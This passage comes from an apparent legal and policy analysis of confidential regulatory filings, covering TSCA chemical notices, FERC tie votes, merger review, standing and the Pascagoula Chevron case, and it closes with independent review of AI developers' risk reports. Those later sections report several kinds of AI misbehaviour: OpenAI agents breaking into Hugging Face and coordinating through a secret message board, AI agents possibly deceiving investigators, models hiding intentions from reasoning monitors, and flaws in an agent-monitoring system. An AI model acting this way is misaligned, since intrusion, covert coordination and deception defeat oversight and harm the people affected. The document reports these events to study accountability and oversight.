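| TSCA section 14(d) | EPA, under categories set by Congress | Use them for the official or medical purpose | Up to a year in prison for wilful disclosure |
| FDA advisory panel | FDA | Advise and vote, mostly in public | Prosecution |
| Protective order | The judge | Argue from them in court, under seal where necessary | Contempt of court |
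| Article 40 | The national regulator | Publish the results, free of charge | Loss of access |

Researchers have been able to apply for internal data under Article 40 only since October 29, 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, so there has been little time for studies to appear. The first fine involved a separate and simpler right, access to data that is already public on a platform. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing this access. If a platform resists sharing data its users can already see, a regulator should expect more resistance over internal files.

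### Morten's case for disclosure with conditions

Christopher Morten, an American law professor, argues in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (2023) that agencies could share many more corporate secrets than they do. In Morten's view, trade secret law is mainly concerned with unfair use by competitors, while researchers, journalists and patient groups usually want the information for other purposes. Officials tend to treat disclosure as all or nothing, as FOIA does, but an agency could choose such recipients and make them agree to limits on how they use the information and whom they tell. The secret would then keep most of its commercial value.

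This approach also reduces the constitutional risk. Monsanto complained that competitors would benefit from its data, and that harm is much smaller when readers are forbidden to share the data with competitors.

An agency may lack the legal authority to grant this access. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) the Supreme Court held that an agency's regulation can lift the Trade Secrets Act's ban on disclosure only if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it. Morten's proposal therefore works best where Congress has left an agency some discretion. It couldn't open merger files, because section 7A(h) forbids their disclosure. The list in section 14(d) also leaves EPA little room to add new kinds of reader.

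### Reviews of unredacted AI risk reports

Some AI developers already voluntarily show confidential material to outsiders they choose. The best-documented cases involve METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. In October 2025, METR published a review of how OpenAI had tested whether someone could retrain one of its open models for dangerous purposes (METR 2025). The terms were strict in this early case, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval for the text.

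That month METR also reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic supplied the report both with and without redactions and asked for public comment on the redactions. METR considered what kind of information Anthropic had hidden, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the company had struck a reasonable balance between confidentiality and transparency, and whether anything hidden was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

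METR found the redactions reasonable. The only material ones concerned how much more capable the new models were than earlier ones. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used for training, but it kept the estimate secret. METR couldn't verify it.

METR learned more from asking questions than from reading the blacked-out passages. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to stop writing down bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report. METR also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published.

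In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, from which Anthropic had removed five passages. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic labelled four of them as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and thought Anthropic should also have cited operational security for the public safety passage. It supported all five removals on balance but believed Anthropic could release part of one passage with little downside. The removed text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

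Private correspondence seems to have mattered more here too. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and its account of changes in scale and training helped persuade METR that the previous model's good behaviour was not strong evidence about the new one. METR reworded this point to reveal less during the company's publication review. It didn't assess whether Anthropic should have put its private answers in the report. Readers can see where a document has been redacted, but they can't tell when the company has left a fact out entirely.

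Anthropic could also have vetoed the entire review, but it had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. After Anthropic revised its report in response to criticism, METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions and recommended the earlier review so readers could see what it had originally objected to.

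The veto didn't prevent harsh criticism of another Anthropic report, which claimed a very low risk that Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) called the evidence inadequate, although METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including the model's months in public use. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none thought the model met the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. METR learned through correspondence that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question, which no one could have discovered from the public report alone.

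The three reviews took 69, 21 and 52 days from the official start to the final text or the last draft sent to Anthropic. All three would fit into a 90-day waiting period, but only the second would fit into the 30 days that merger agencies usually have. All three finished after the models' release, so they are stronger evidence that outsiders can check a file than that they can do so in time to affect a decision. In October and November 2026, METR published two more reviews, of sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

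### The August 2026 investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes their work as a third-party assessment that informed the company's own analysis.

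Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their investigation in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI defined the dates they could examine, and the parties agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation were adequate.

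The visit was planned for two days but grew to six, because OpenAI twice invited the three investigators back to fill gaps in the data. They began with about 285 agent transcripts that OpenAI had picked out as relevant to the intrusion. By the third visit they also had 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used a secret message board, and 1.2 million entries from the board. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers but couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI paid them nothing, though it covered an estimated $400,000 of computing costs.

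OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators tried to agree with OpenAI on wording to tell readers about each removal. They state at the top of their report whether any important removal went unexplained, and in this case none did. Readers can see, for example, that OpenAI removed some context about how it trained and used the main model.

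The limits still drew criticism. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a newspaper report that the company had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. The one-week figure is nearly right. Wijk and colleagues could in principle look back to June 26, but virtually all of their data dated from July 7 or later.

Readers learned less about a second exercise at OpenAI that summer. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two worked under escort on company devices that never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got only a broad summary, and because the researchers couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it, readers can't tell which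 omissions were the researchers' choice.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea (Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). An embedded evaluator can see how a company produces its evidence as well as the finished report, and so can much more easily notice a test that the company ran but left out of the report.

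Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two already ran a joint business group, and that an open letter from evaluators opposed such commercial ties. In October Anthropic gave METR broader rights than it gave any other evaluator. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish, those in the middle see more and can publish without approval, and METR is the only evaluator in the top tier.

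OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers with roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Anthropic has no veto but can remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture |
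| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and models from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Terms not stated in thezvi's account |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with selected models and alignment tests | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
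| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The restriction on publishing protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives it some control over testimony against it.

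Altman had promised employee-level access, but thezvi argues that these agreements provide much less. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal chat, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of them will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired made similar criticisms. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase, so later ones may go further.

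### Objections and replies

A reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR's need for good relationships with companies affected the project's design and some of its judgments, including a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. Refusing payment, as METR did at OpenAI, removes only part of the pressure, because the company still controls access.

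Under a notice law, the regulator could choose the reviewers and pay them from a levy on filers. But reviewers who depend on the regulator may hesitate to criticise its decision not to object. A safer design would let the regulator appoint some reviewers and would admit others who meet published criteria, as Article 40 does. The filer would then have no say in the choice, and the regulator couldn't keep out everyone who disagreed with it.

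The shortage of experts is harder to solve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and points out that banks get whole teams of resident examiners. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they relied on AI agents, running on one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of it. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

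A small team can still be useful without reading everything. It can start with the claims the conclusion depends on and check a random sample of the rest. METR found the flaw in Anthropic's survey by concentrating on the main evidence for one claim. The team should also publish a list of what it didn't examine, because readers may otherwise take its silence as approval.

Every extra reader increases the risk of a leak. CNA reports that companies worry evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Companies run the same risk whenever an employee leaves, and already use contracts and access controls to manage it. Those controls give less protection against a hostile state. The best defence against that threat is to give readers only what they need. For instance, a reviewer may need to query a model and see its test records, but rarely needs a copy of the model.

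Strict rules against leaks can also discourage employees from talking to reviewers. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its policies on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva, two of them said they believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, staff need to know in advance what they may tell a reviewer, and a notice law could protect them if they stay within those limits.

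The public has to trust reviewers whose work it can't fully check, but it can check who chose and paid them, what they asked to see, what the company refused, and whether they have ever criticised a company that let them in. A second team could repeat part of the work without seeing the first team's conclusions. If the confidentiality claims expire, as many do under TSCA after ten years, outsiders can also compare the old review with the full file. Ten years is too long to wait for a warning, but reviewers who know the file will become public have a reason to be careful.

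## Challenging a regulator's decision not to object

An outsider who has studied the public copy of a notice, or a vetted reviewer's report on it, may conclude that the regulator should have stopped the activity. The outsider can sue, but before an American judge will examine the file to see whether the regulator was right, the outsider must show that the regulator made a decision, that it was final, that the law limited the regulator's choice, and that the outcome harms the outsider personally. Under a notice law, even proving that there was a decision can be difficult, because the regulator can let an activity begin by doing nothing.

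### A tie vote over electricity prices

The D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2016) shows how a waiting period can end with nothing for a court to review. Under the Federal Power Act, a utility files a new rate with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), and the rate takes effect after 60 days unless FERC orders otherwise. The Act also makes unreasonable rates unlawful.

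ISO New England, the nonprofit that runs the region's electricity markets, holds an annual auction in which power companies promise to have capacity available three years later. Too few companies competed in February 2014, so administrative pricing rules set the price instead. The region's capacity costs rose from about $1.2 billion to about $3 billion. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the state of Connecticut blamed abuse of market power and asked FERC to examine the result.

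FERC had only four commissioners at the time, and they split two to two on whether to examine the prices or approve them. On September 16, 2014, FERC's secretary announced that the 60 days had run out and the rates had taken effect. When the objectors asked for a rehearing, the secretary replied that there was no order to rehear.

The court agreed and dismissed the case. FERC acts by majority vote, so a tie is not an act of the agency, and the secretary's notice only reported what had happened. The tie was also not final, because a final decision completes the agency's deliberations and has legal consequences, and FERC had reached an impasse.

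The objectors also argued that FERC had unlawfully failed to act. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on suing federal agencies, a court can review a failure to act only if the law required the agency to take a specific action. The judges compared two earlier cases in which an agency hadn't responded by a deadline. The first concerned gambling agreements between states and tribes. If the Interior Secretary doesn't act on an agreement within 45 days, it takes effect, but "only to the extent" that it complies with the law. The D.C. Circuit had held that those words oblige the Secretary to reject an unlawful agreement. The second concerned a telecommunications law under which a company's petition "shall be deemed granted" if the regulator doesn't deny it in time. The court had said that Congress granted the petition in that case and the regulator took no action.

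The judges decided that the electricity law was more like the telecommunications law because it declares unreasonable rates unlawful but does not require FERC to reject them. The wording of a notice law can therefore determine whether anyone can challenge a regulator's silence, so its drafters should state explicitly whether such challenges are allowed.

The judges were uncomfortable with the result. FERC's chair had claimed that the agency had no authority to review the prices if the auction had followed approved rules. The court called this reading "questionable at best" but could not correct it because it lacked jurisdiction. It added that any unfairness was for Congress to fix.

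### Congress turns the tie into an order

In 2018, Congress made it possible to challenge some rate changes that take effect because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) failed to act. If the 60-day notice period expires because FERC's commissioners are split two against two, or because it has too few members to act, the law treats that failure as an order accepting the new rate. Each commissioner must add a written explanation to the record. An objector can ask for a rehearing and then go to court, even if the tie continues.

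The 2018 amendment covers only a tie or the lack of a quorum. The Fair RATES Act, a bill that the House of Representatives passed after the 2016 ruling, was broader. According to the law firm Akin Gump, it referred to "any absence of action" by FERC that lets a rate take effect. If a full commission let the deadline pass, the 2016 ruling would apparently still prevent review.

The Third Circuit's decision in *PJM Power Providers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023) shows how the new procedure works. PJM, which runs the grid for about 50 million people in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, wanted to narrow a rule that raised low bids in its capacity auctions and applied widely to state-subsidized power plants. FERC's commissioners split two to two, and the change took effect in September 2021. Associations of power generators and two state utility commissions sued.

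The generators argued that a divided agency has no reasons of its own, so a court must always strike down an order that results from a tie. The Third Circuit rejected this because it would let anyone cancel a rate change just by suing. It treated the commissioners' statements, for and against, as evidence of the agency's reasoning. The states wanted the judges to decide for themselves whether the new rule was reasonable, but the court applied the usual deferential test and denied all three petitions.

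The challengers lost, but unlike Public Citizen, they got a ruling on whether the change had a rational basis. The D.C. Circuit (2023) also considered a case that began with a tied FERC vote on a new electricity transmission service in the Southeast.

### When the law leaves the choice to the regulator

A court may still refuse to review a clear decision if the law leaves the matter to the agency's discretion. The leading case is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection asked FDA to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for executions. FDA refused, and the prisoners sued. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. It reasoned that an agency has to decide which violations deserve its limited staff and whether it is likely to win, and that an agency does not use its power against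 anyone when it declines to act. The Court compared such a refusal to a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges.

The presumption is overcome if the statute sets out how the agency is to use its enforcement powers. The Court also left open the possibility of a different result if an agency refuses to act only because it wrongly thinks it lacks the power, or adopts a policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its duties.

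A non-objection resembles the refusal in Heckler because the regulator leaves a firm alone. It also resembles a permit, because a notice law forbids the activity until the waiting period ends, and the firm then gains a legal freedom. Judges are likely to look to the statute's verbs to decide whether they can review a non-objection. In the New England case, the D.C. Circuit pointed out that FERC "may" suspend a rate, and that the Act gives no standard for when it should. The Supreme Court had refused in 1979 to review a decision not to investigate railway charges under a similar law.

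The 2016 amendments changed TSCA from one kind of statute to the other. Before then, EPA dropped about 80% of new chemical submissions from further review and let them go to market without a risk determination, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. A neighbour who objected would have had no finding to attack, and EPA would have had a strong argument under *Heckler*. Now, unless the firm withdraws its notice, EPA must make a finding before the chemical can go ahead. The table covers the 2,299 notices that EPA completed between the amendments and July 1, 2025.

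| Outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EPA allowed the activity without restrictions | 787 | 34% |
| EPA allowed it with restrictions | 1,016 | 44% |
| EPA barred it, at least until the firm supplied more information | 23 | 1% |
| The firm withdrew the notice | 473 | 21% |

Nine of the 23 prohibitions, the orders against Inhance, failed in the Fifth Circuit.

Under TSCA, "any person" has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review an order restricting a new chemical. The provision does not list findings that a chemical needs no restrictions, so a challenger would probably have to sue under the APA in a district court. Review is therefore less certain for the 787 unrestricted approvals, which a worried outsider might most want to contest.

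### Who has standing to sue

A challenger needs standing to sue in federal court, which means having a concrete injury that the regulator's action caused and that a ruling could remedy. Disagreeing with the regulator is not enough. An association can sue for its members if at least one of them would have standing.

People who live beside a plant have a good chance of meeting this test, but people who face a small risk spread across the country will find it harder. In a 2006 case about a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, the D.C. Circuit accepted that a lifetime skin cancer risk of about 1 in 200,000 was enough. The Natural Resources Defense Council had nearly half a million members, so the court could expect at least two of them to fall ill, an argument that a neighbourhood association with 200 members could not have made.

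Confidentiality makes standing harder to prove. A resident can't show that she lives near the source of a new chemical if the public copy of the notice omits the plant's location. A company can't easily show that it will lose sales to a product whose use is secret.

Being denied information can count as an injury. In its 2019 ruling on reverse-engineering questions, the D.C. Circuit held that Environmental Defense Fund had informational standing. The group had to show that TSCA, as the group read it, required EPA to publish chemical identities, and that there was no reason to doubt the information would help it. The group used such information in its research and education, so it qualified without identifying a member who had been near a particular chemical.

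Informational standing lets a group sue for documents, but does not by itself let the group sue to stop manufacturing. It also depends on a statute that requires disclosure, so it does not apply to merger filings, which are confidential under section 7A(h). The Supreme Court weakened it in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) by suggesting that a group denied a document must also show that the denial has some further harmful effect.

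### Plastic-based fuels in Pascagoula

*Cherokee Concerned Citizens v. EPA* shows how the time for a challenge can run out while key information is still secret. In June 2021 Chevron filed notices for 18 chemicals that it planned to make from plastic waste, mostly as fuels or ingredients for fuels. EPA announced the filings that July, giving generic names for the chemicals and listing the company only as "Chevron". It left out the planned production site, Chevron's refinery in Pascagoula, Mississippi.

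In August 2022, EPA issued an order allowing production. Cherokee Concerned Citizens, a volunteer group whose members live about a mile from the refinery, argued in its *Petitioner's Proof Opening Brief* (2024) that the order broke the law. EPA had estimated that one of the chemicals could give cancer to 1 in 4 people exposed to its air pollution over the long term, which is 250,000 times the benchmark of 1 in a million that EPA generally uses. For another chemical, it had estimated a cancer risk of 7 in 100 from eating contaminated fish. According to the group, the order required gloves and other workplace precautions but set no limits on releases into the air or water around the refinery.

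EPA announced nothing when it approved the order. Sixty-five days after Chevron signed it, EPA staff put a heavily redacted copy in ChemView, an online database of chemical records. The group's brief describes what would have happened to a resident who went looking for it:

- A search for orders under "Chevron", or under the name of the Pascagoula refinery, returned nothing.
- A search by notice number also failed if the resident copied the numbers from EPA's announcement, because the announcement used en dashes and the database used hyphens.
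- The announcement told readers to look for the decision on a different website, which did not have it.
- The order itself didn't give the production site, because EPA had agreed to Chevron's request to name the parent company instead.

The residents' group says it learned of the order only on February 23, 2023, when ProPublica reported on it, and the group sued on April 7. EPA argued that the public could have found the order, and asked the court to dismiss the case as late. Whether the suit was late depended on when the 60-day period for suing began.

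| Start of the 60 days | Who argued for it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| September 8, 2022, two weeks after Chevron signed the order | EPA | November 7, 2022 |
| October 29, 2022, when the order went into the database | EPA, as an alternative | December 28, 2022 |
| February 23, 2023, when the press reported the order | The residents | April 24, 2023 |

Under EPA's main argument, an outsider who found the order as soon as it went online would have had nine days to hire a lawyer and sue. The residents replied that an agency "issues" an order only when it gives the public reasonable notice. In case the court disagreed, they also asked it to extend the deadline because they had been diligent and could not have known about the order. The court put off deciding whether the suit was late until it considered the rest of the case.

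EPA then asked the court, in its *Unopposed Motion for Voluntary Remand* (2024), to send the matter back so the agency could withdraw the order and review the chemicals again. EPA still maintained that the lawsuit was late, but said it had "substantial concerns" that the order might have been a mistake. The residents agreed to the request but wanted the judges to cancel the order themselves.

EPA said that its figures overestimated the fuels' risk because it had combined several cautious assumptions. It also told ProPublica that the figure of 1 in 4, which the order attributed to smokestacks, described exhaust from boats and aircraft burning the fuels. If so, the residents had sued partly over a risk that would fall on other people, though they could hardly have known this from the order.

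EPA explained the overestimate in a 2023 document, written after it approved the order. Courts normally judge a decision on the record the agency had at the time, so EPA could not have relied on the later analysis to defend the order. The usual remedy is for the agency to decide again with a better record, as EPA proposed.

EPA withdrew the order on December 18, 2024, before anyone had started making the chemicals (EPA, 2025). The residents got most of what they wanted, apparently without a ruling on the deadline. Other residents in their position may therefore face the same argument, and they may not have a reporter to tell them about the order.

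### Other routes for mergers and devices

| Notice | Must the regulator make a finding? | Can an outsider ask a court to review the decision to let the activity go ahead? | What else can the outsider do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity rate | No, though commissioners must explain a tie | After an order, a tie or the loss of a quorum, but probably not after other silence | Complain to FERC about the rate once it is in force |
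| New chemical | Yes, since 2016 | Yes, though the route depends on the type of finding | Petition EPA to restrict the chemical |
| Merger | No | Almost certainly not | Sue the merging firms |
| Medical device | Yes | In principle | Ask FDA to act, or sue the manufacturer after an injury |

Section 7A(i) of the Clayton Act provides that neither an action by the merger agencies nor a failure to act prevents a later case against the merger. The end of the waiting period is therefore not a final judgment that the merger is lawful. But the section gives outsiders no right to a review of the agencies' failure to act. To challenge the merger, they have to bring their own antitrust case and prove that it harms competition.

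A private lawsuit against a merger can succeed even after a regulator has decided not to object. In 2012 the Department of Justice (DOJ) investigated the merger of two makers of doorskins, the panels that form the front and back of a moulded door, and took no action. Steves and Sons, a Texas company that bought doorskins, later complained to DOJ, which investigated a second time and still took no action. Steves sued, convinced a jury that the merger was unlawful, and obtained an order requiring the merged firm to sell a factory. The Fourth Circuit upheld the order in 2021, more than eight years after the merger.

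A private case avoids much of the secrecy around merger filings. Section 7A(h) restricts the agencies, not the merging firms, so a plaintiff can generally demand the firms' own documents from them. But the plaintiff must first have enough evidence to get past the early stages of a lawsuit, and enough money to continue. The Supreme Court held in *Cargill v. Monfort* (1986) that a rival can't sue merely because the merged firm will charge lower prices.

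For medical devices, an outsider has a written FDA decision to challenge and a legal standard, substantial equivalence, to judge it by. Yet outsiders seldom seem to challenge a clearance in court. A patient usually has no reason to look into a clearance until a device has hurt her, and by then she wants compensation from its maker. The Supreme Court left that route open in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), where a woman's pacemaker had failed. The manufacturer argued that federal regulation of the device barred her state-law claims. The Court disagreed, partly because the FDA uses 510(k) review to determine whether a device is equivalent to an older one, not whether it is safe.

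Convincing FDA that it made a mistake may not be enough to get a clearance reversed quickly. In 2008 FDA cleared a collagen implant for injured knees, but it later decided that the clearance was an error and cancelled it. The implant's owner sued, and in *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell* (2014) the D.C. Circuit ruled that FDA should have used the formal procedure for reclassifying a device, which gives the public notice and a chance to comment. Chevron's order was easier to undo because it was based on an agreement, and EPA said it could withdraw its consent.

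### Reasoned non-objections in the European Union

European Union law gives outsiders more information to use in a challenge. When the European Commission clears a merger, even after only a first-stage review, it adopts a decision with reasons and publishes a version without business secrets. The published version often replaces an exact market share with a range, such as 20–30%. Member states also notify the Commission of state aid, meaning government support for particular companies, and the Commission may respond with a similar decision, called a "decision not to raise objections". In both systems, a proposal can go ahead if the Commission misses its deadline, but the Commission normally issues a written decision.

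In the EU, competitors can challenge these decisions in the General Court if the decisions affect them closely enough. In a state aid case, a competitor can argue that the Commission had reason for doubt and should have opened a full investigation, where the competitor could have commented. It doesn't have to prove that the aid was unlawful. Ordinary consumers have much more trouble getting into court, so the system works better for business rivals than for people like the Pascagoula residents.

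The time limit is also fairer to outsiders, who have two months from the decision's publication or, if it is not published, from the day they learn of it. Under a similar rule in TSCA, the residents would have won the argument about Chevron's order if they learned of the order when they say they did.

When a regulator must give reasons, a court can also strike down its decision because those reasons are inadequate. In 2020 the Commission approved €3.4 billion of Dutch aid for the airline KLM. Ryanair challenged the approval, and in 2021 the General Court annulled it because the Commission had not properly explained the relevance of earlier French aid to Air France, which belongs to the same group as KLM. The court left the approval in effect while the Commission prepared a new decision, so KLM did not have to repay the money during the pandemic.

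Legal challenges can leave companies uncertain for years about whether their merger will stand. In 2004 the European Commission allowed Sony and Bertelsmann to combine their recorded music businesses. An association of independent labels challenged the approval in court and won in 2006, about two years after the new company began operating. The Commission reviewed the merger again and cleared it a second time, and in 2008 the Court of Justice overturned the 2006 judgment.

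### How courts handle sealed records

A judge can usually read the whole file, including the confidential parts. The agency gives the court a complete record and a public version, and a protective order specifies which of the challenger's lawyers and experts may see the complete record. In the D.C. Circuit, a party that refers to sealed material files two versions of its brief. Judges can also close part of a hearing and publish an opinion with passages removed. TSCA expressly lets EPA disclose CBI that is relevant to a proceeding under the Act, but EPA must preserve confidentiality as far as practicable without impairing the proceeding.

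The public copy of the Pascagoula residents' brief seems to have gone through this process. In one paragraph about the production site, text is missing between the opening word, "Indeed", and a statement that EPA agreed to Chevron's request. The residents' lawyers presumably knew the missing words but may not have been free to share them with the residents.

That restriction can weaken a case. Suppose Larkfield's neighbours challenge EPA's decision on the gearbox additive. They know that the plant discharges into a stretch of river that nearly dries up in August, but their lawyer, who can read the production volume and the release figure when they can't, may not know this or ask about it. A protective order that lets the neighbours appoint an independent chemist to see the figures would help, since the chemist could ask them about the river without revealing how much Larkfield releases.

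Secrecy is also harder to justify once a dispute reaches court, because the public has an interest in knowing what judges relied on. The Supreme Court accepted in *Nixon v. Warner Communications* (1978) that a court may withhold business information whose release would harm a company's competitive position, but the D.C. Circuit expects judges to weigh such harm against the public's need for access. In *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2017), it applied this approach to briefs and evidence containing information an insurer had given its regulators in confidence. It held that the statute requiring the regulators to keep the information confidential did not automatically keep the court's copies sealed.

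If an outsider challenges a regulator's decision not to object, more of the firm's filing could become public. A judge would still protect a formula or a customer list in most cases, but might be less willing to keep a figure secret if the ruling depends on it.

None of these procedures helps an outsider who is still deciding whether to sue. She has only the public copy to work from and a short deadline to meet. If she has filed a FOIA request, the response will come after the deadline. She may drop a good case because she can't see the evidence for it. She may also sue over an objection without knowing that the sealed file contains an answer to it.

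### What review costs the firms that file

Firms value the end of a waiting period because they can then invest. Chevron filed its notices in June 2021, received permission 14 months later and lost it in December 2024. A company that had built new equipment after receiving permission might have had to leave it idle.

A lawsuit does not necessarily stop the activity, however. Under the Federal Power Act, a challenge does not suspend FERC's order unless the court decides otherwise. PJM's new auction rule stayed in force for the 26 months between the tie vote and the Third Circuit's judgment. A court that finds a mistake can also send the decision back without cancelling it if cancellation would be too disruptive. These rules reduce the burden on filers, but an outsider may win after the harm has happened.

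The duty to make a finding may cause more delay than the lawsuits. EPA says the 2016 amendments increased its new chemicals workload about fivefold. On July 1, 2025, it had 436 unfinished notices, although each is supposed to take 90 days. At the fiscal year 2024 pace of 216 completed notices, clearing them would take about two years. Companies also contribute to the delay, since 145 of the 436 notices were waiting on them. Even so, a legislature that requires reasons for every non-objection needs to fund enough staff to write them.

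Most of the legal uncertainty comes from deadlines that are vague or that outsiders can plausibly say they had no chance to meet. Chevron kept its production site out of the order, and two years later EPA was still arguing in court that the residents had sued too late. A law could start the 60-day limit for challenges when the regulator publishes a searchable notice with the firm's name, the location and a short statement of reasons. Firms would then know on day 61 whether they faced a challenge.

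## What frontier AI developers would want kept secret

Suppose Norwick AI, the invented developer from the compute example, has to file an advance notice before it releases a new model. The notice would describe the model, how Norwick built and tested it, and what has gone wrong so far. Norwick would probably prefer to keep most of this private, for different reasons. Some parts matter mainly to rivals, some would help a criminal or a hostile state, and some are sensitive mainly because they are embarrassing.

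### What developers publish now

An early example of withholding is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023, which left out the model's architecture and size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models, but did not say which reason applied to which item.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main general-purpose model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. The table shows some of the results that matter most for a notice.

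| Information | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Who supplied the computing power | 9 |
| Plans for future models or products | 9 |
| Measures against theft of the model | 8 |
| Detailed architecture | 5 |
| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, by the time of release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well safeguards work | 3 |
| Compute used in the final training run | 2 |
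| Sources of licensed data | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall is probably due to harder questions, since 55 of the 100 were new and the team made others stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

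IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A company can evidently answer almost every question and stay in business, but IBM had less to lose from disclosure than a frontier developer would. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Norwick's training run alone would cost more than fifty times as much. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models that, by outside estimates, used the most compute.

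### Rating the contents of a notice

The ratings below are judgements, and a particular notice could justify different ones. "Attacker" here means anyone, including a hostile state, who wants to steal, misuse or tamper with the model.

| Item | Value to a competitor | Value to an attacker | Bearing on safety | Can outsiders estimate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and parameter count | High for a new design, moderate for size | Low, except to a state building its own model | Usually low | Size roughly, design poorly, unless the developer releases the model |
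| Training methods | Very high | Moderate to high for a state building its own model | Moderate, but high for a few methods | Poorly |
| Data sources | High for the exact mix, low for broad types | Moderate, as a guide to where to plant harmful text | Moderate, but high for dangerous material | Some large public sources |
| Compute and hardware | Moderate | Low for the total, moderate for locations | High for the increase since the last tested model | Often, within a range |
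| Planned capabilities and release date | High until launch | Low for the date, moderate for dangerous capabilities | High for capabilities, low for the date | Partly before launch, mostly afterwards |
| Safety test methods | Low to moderate | High if the test contains dangerous material, otherwise low | High | Poorly |
| Test results | Low to moderate | High for a working attack, low for a success rate | Very high | Partly, once they can use the model |
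| Safeguards | Moderate | High for exact filter rules, low for a general description | Very high | Partly, by probing the released model |
| Security measures | Low | High for exact settings, low for a general description | High | Poorly |
| Incidents | Low | High until the developer fixes the weakness | Very high | Only if a victim, an employee or the developer reports them |

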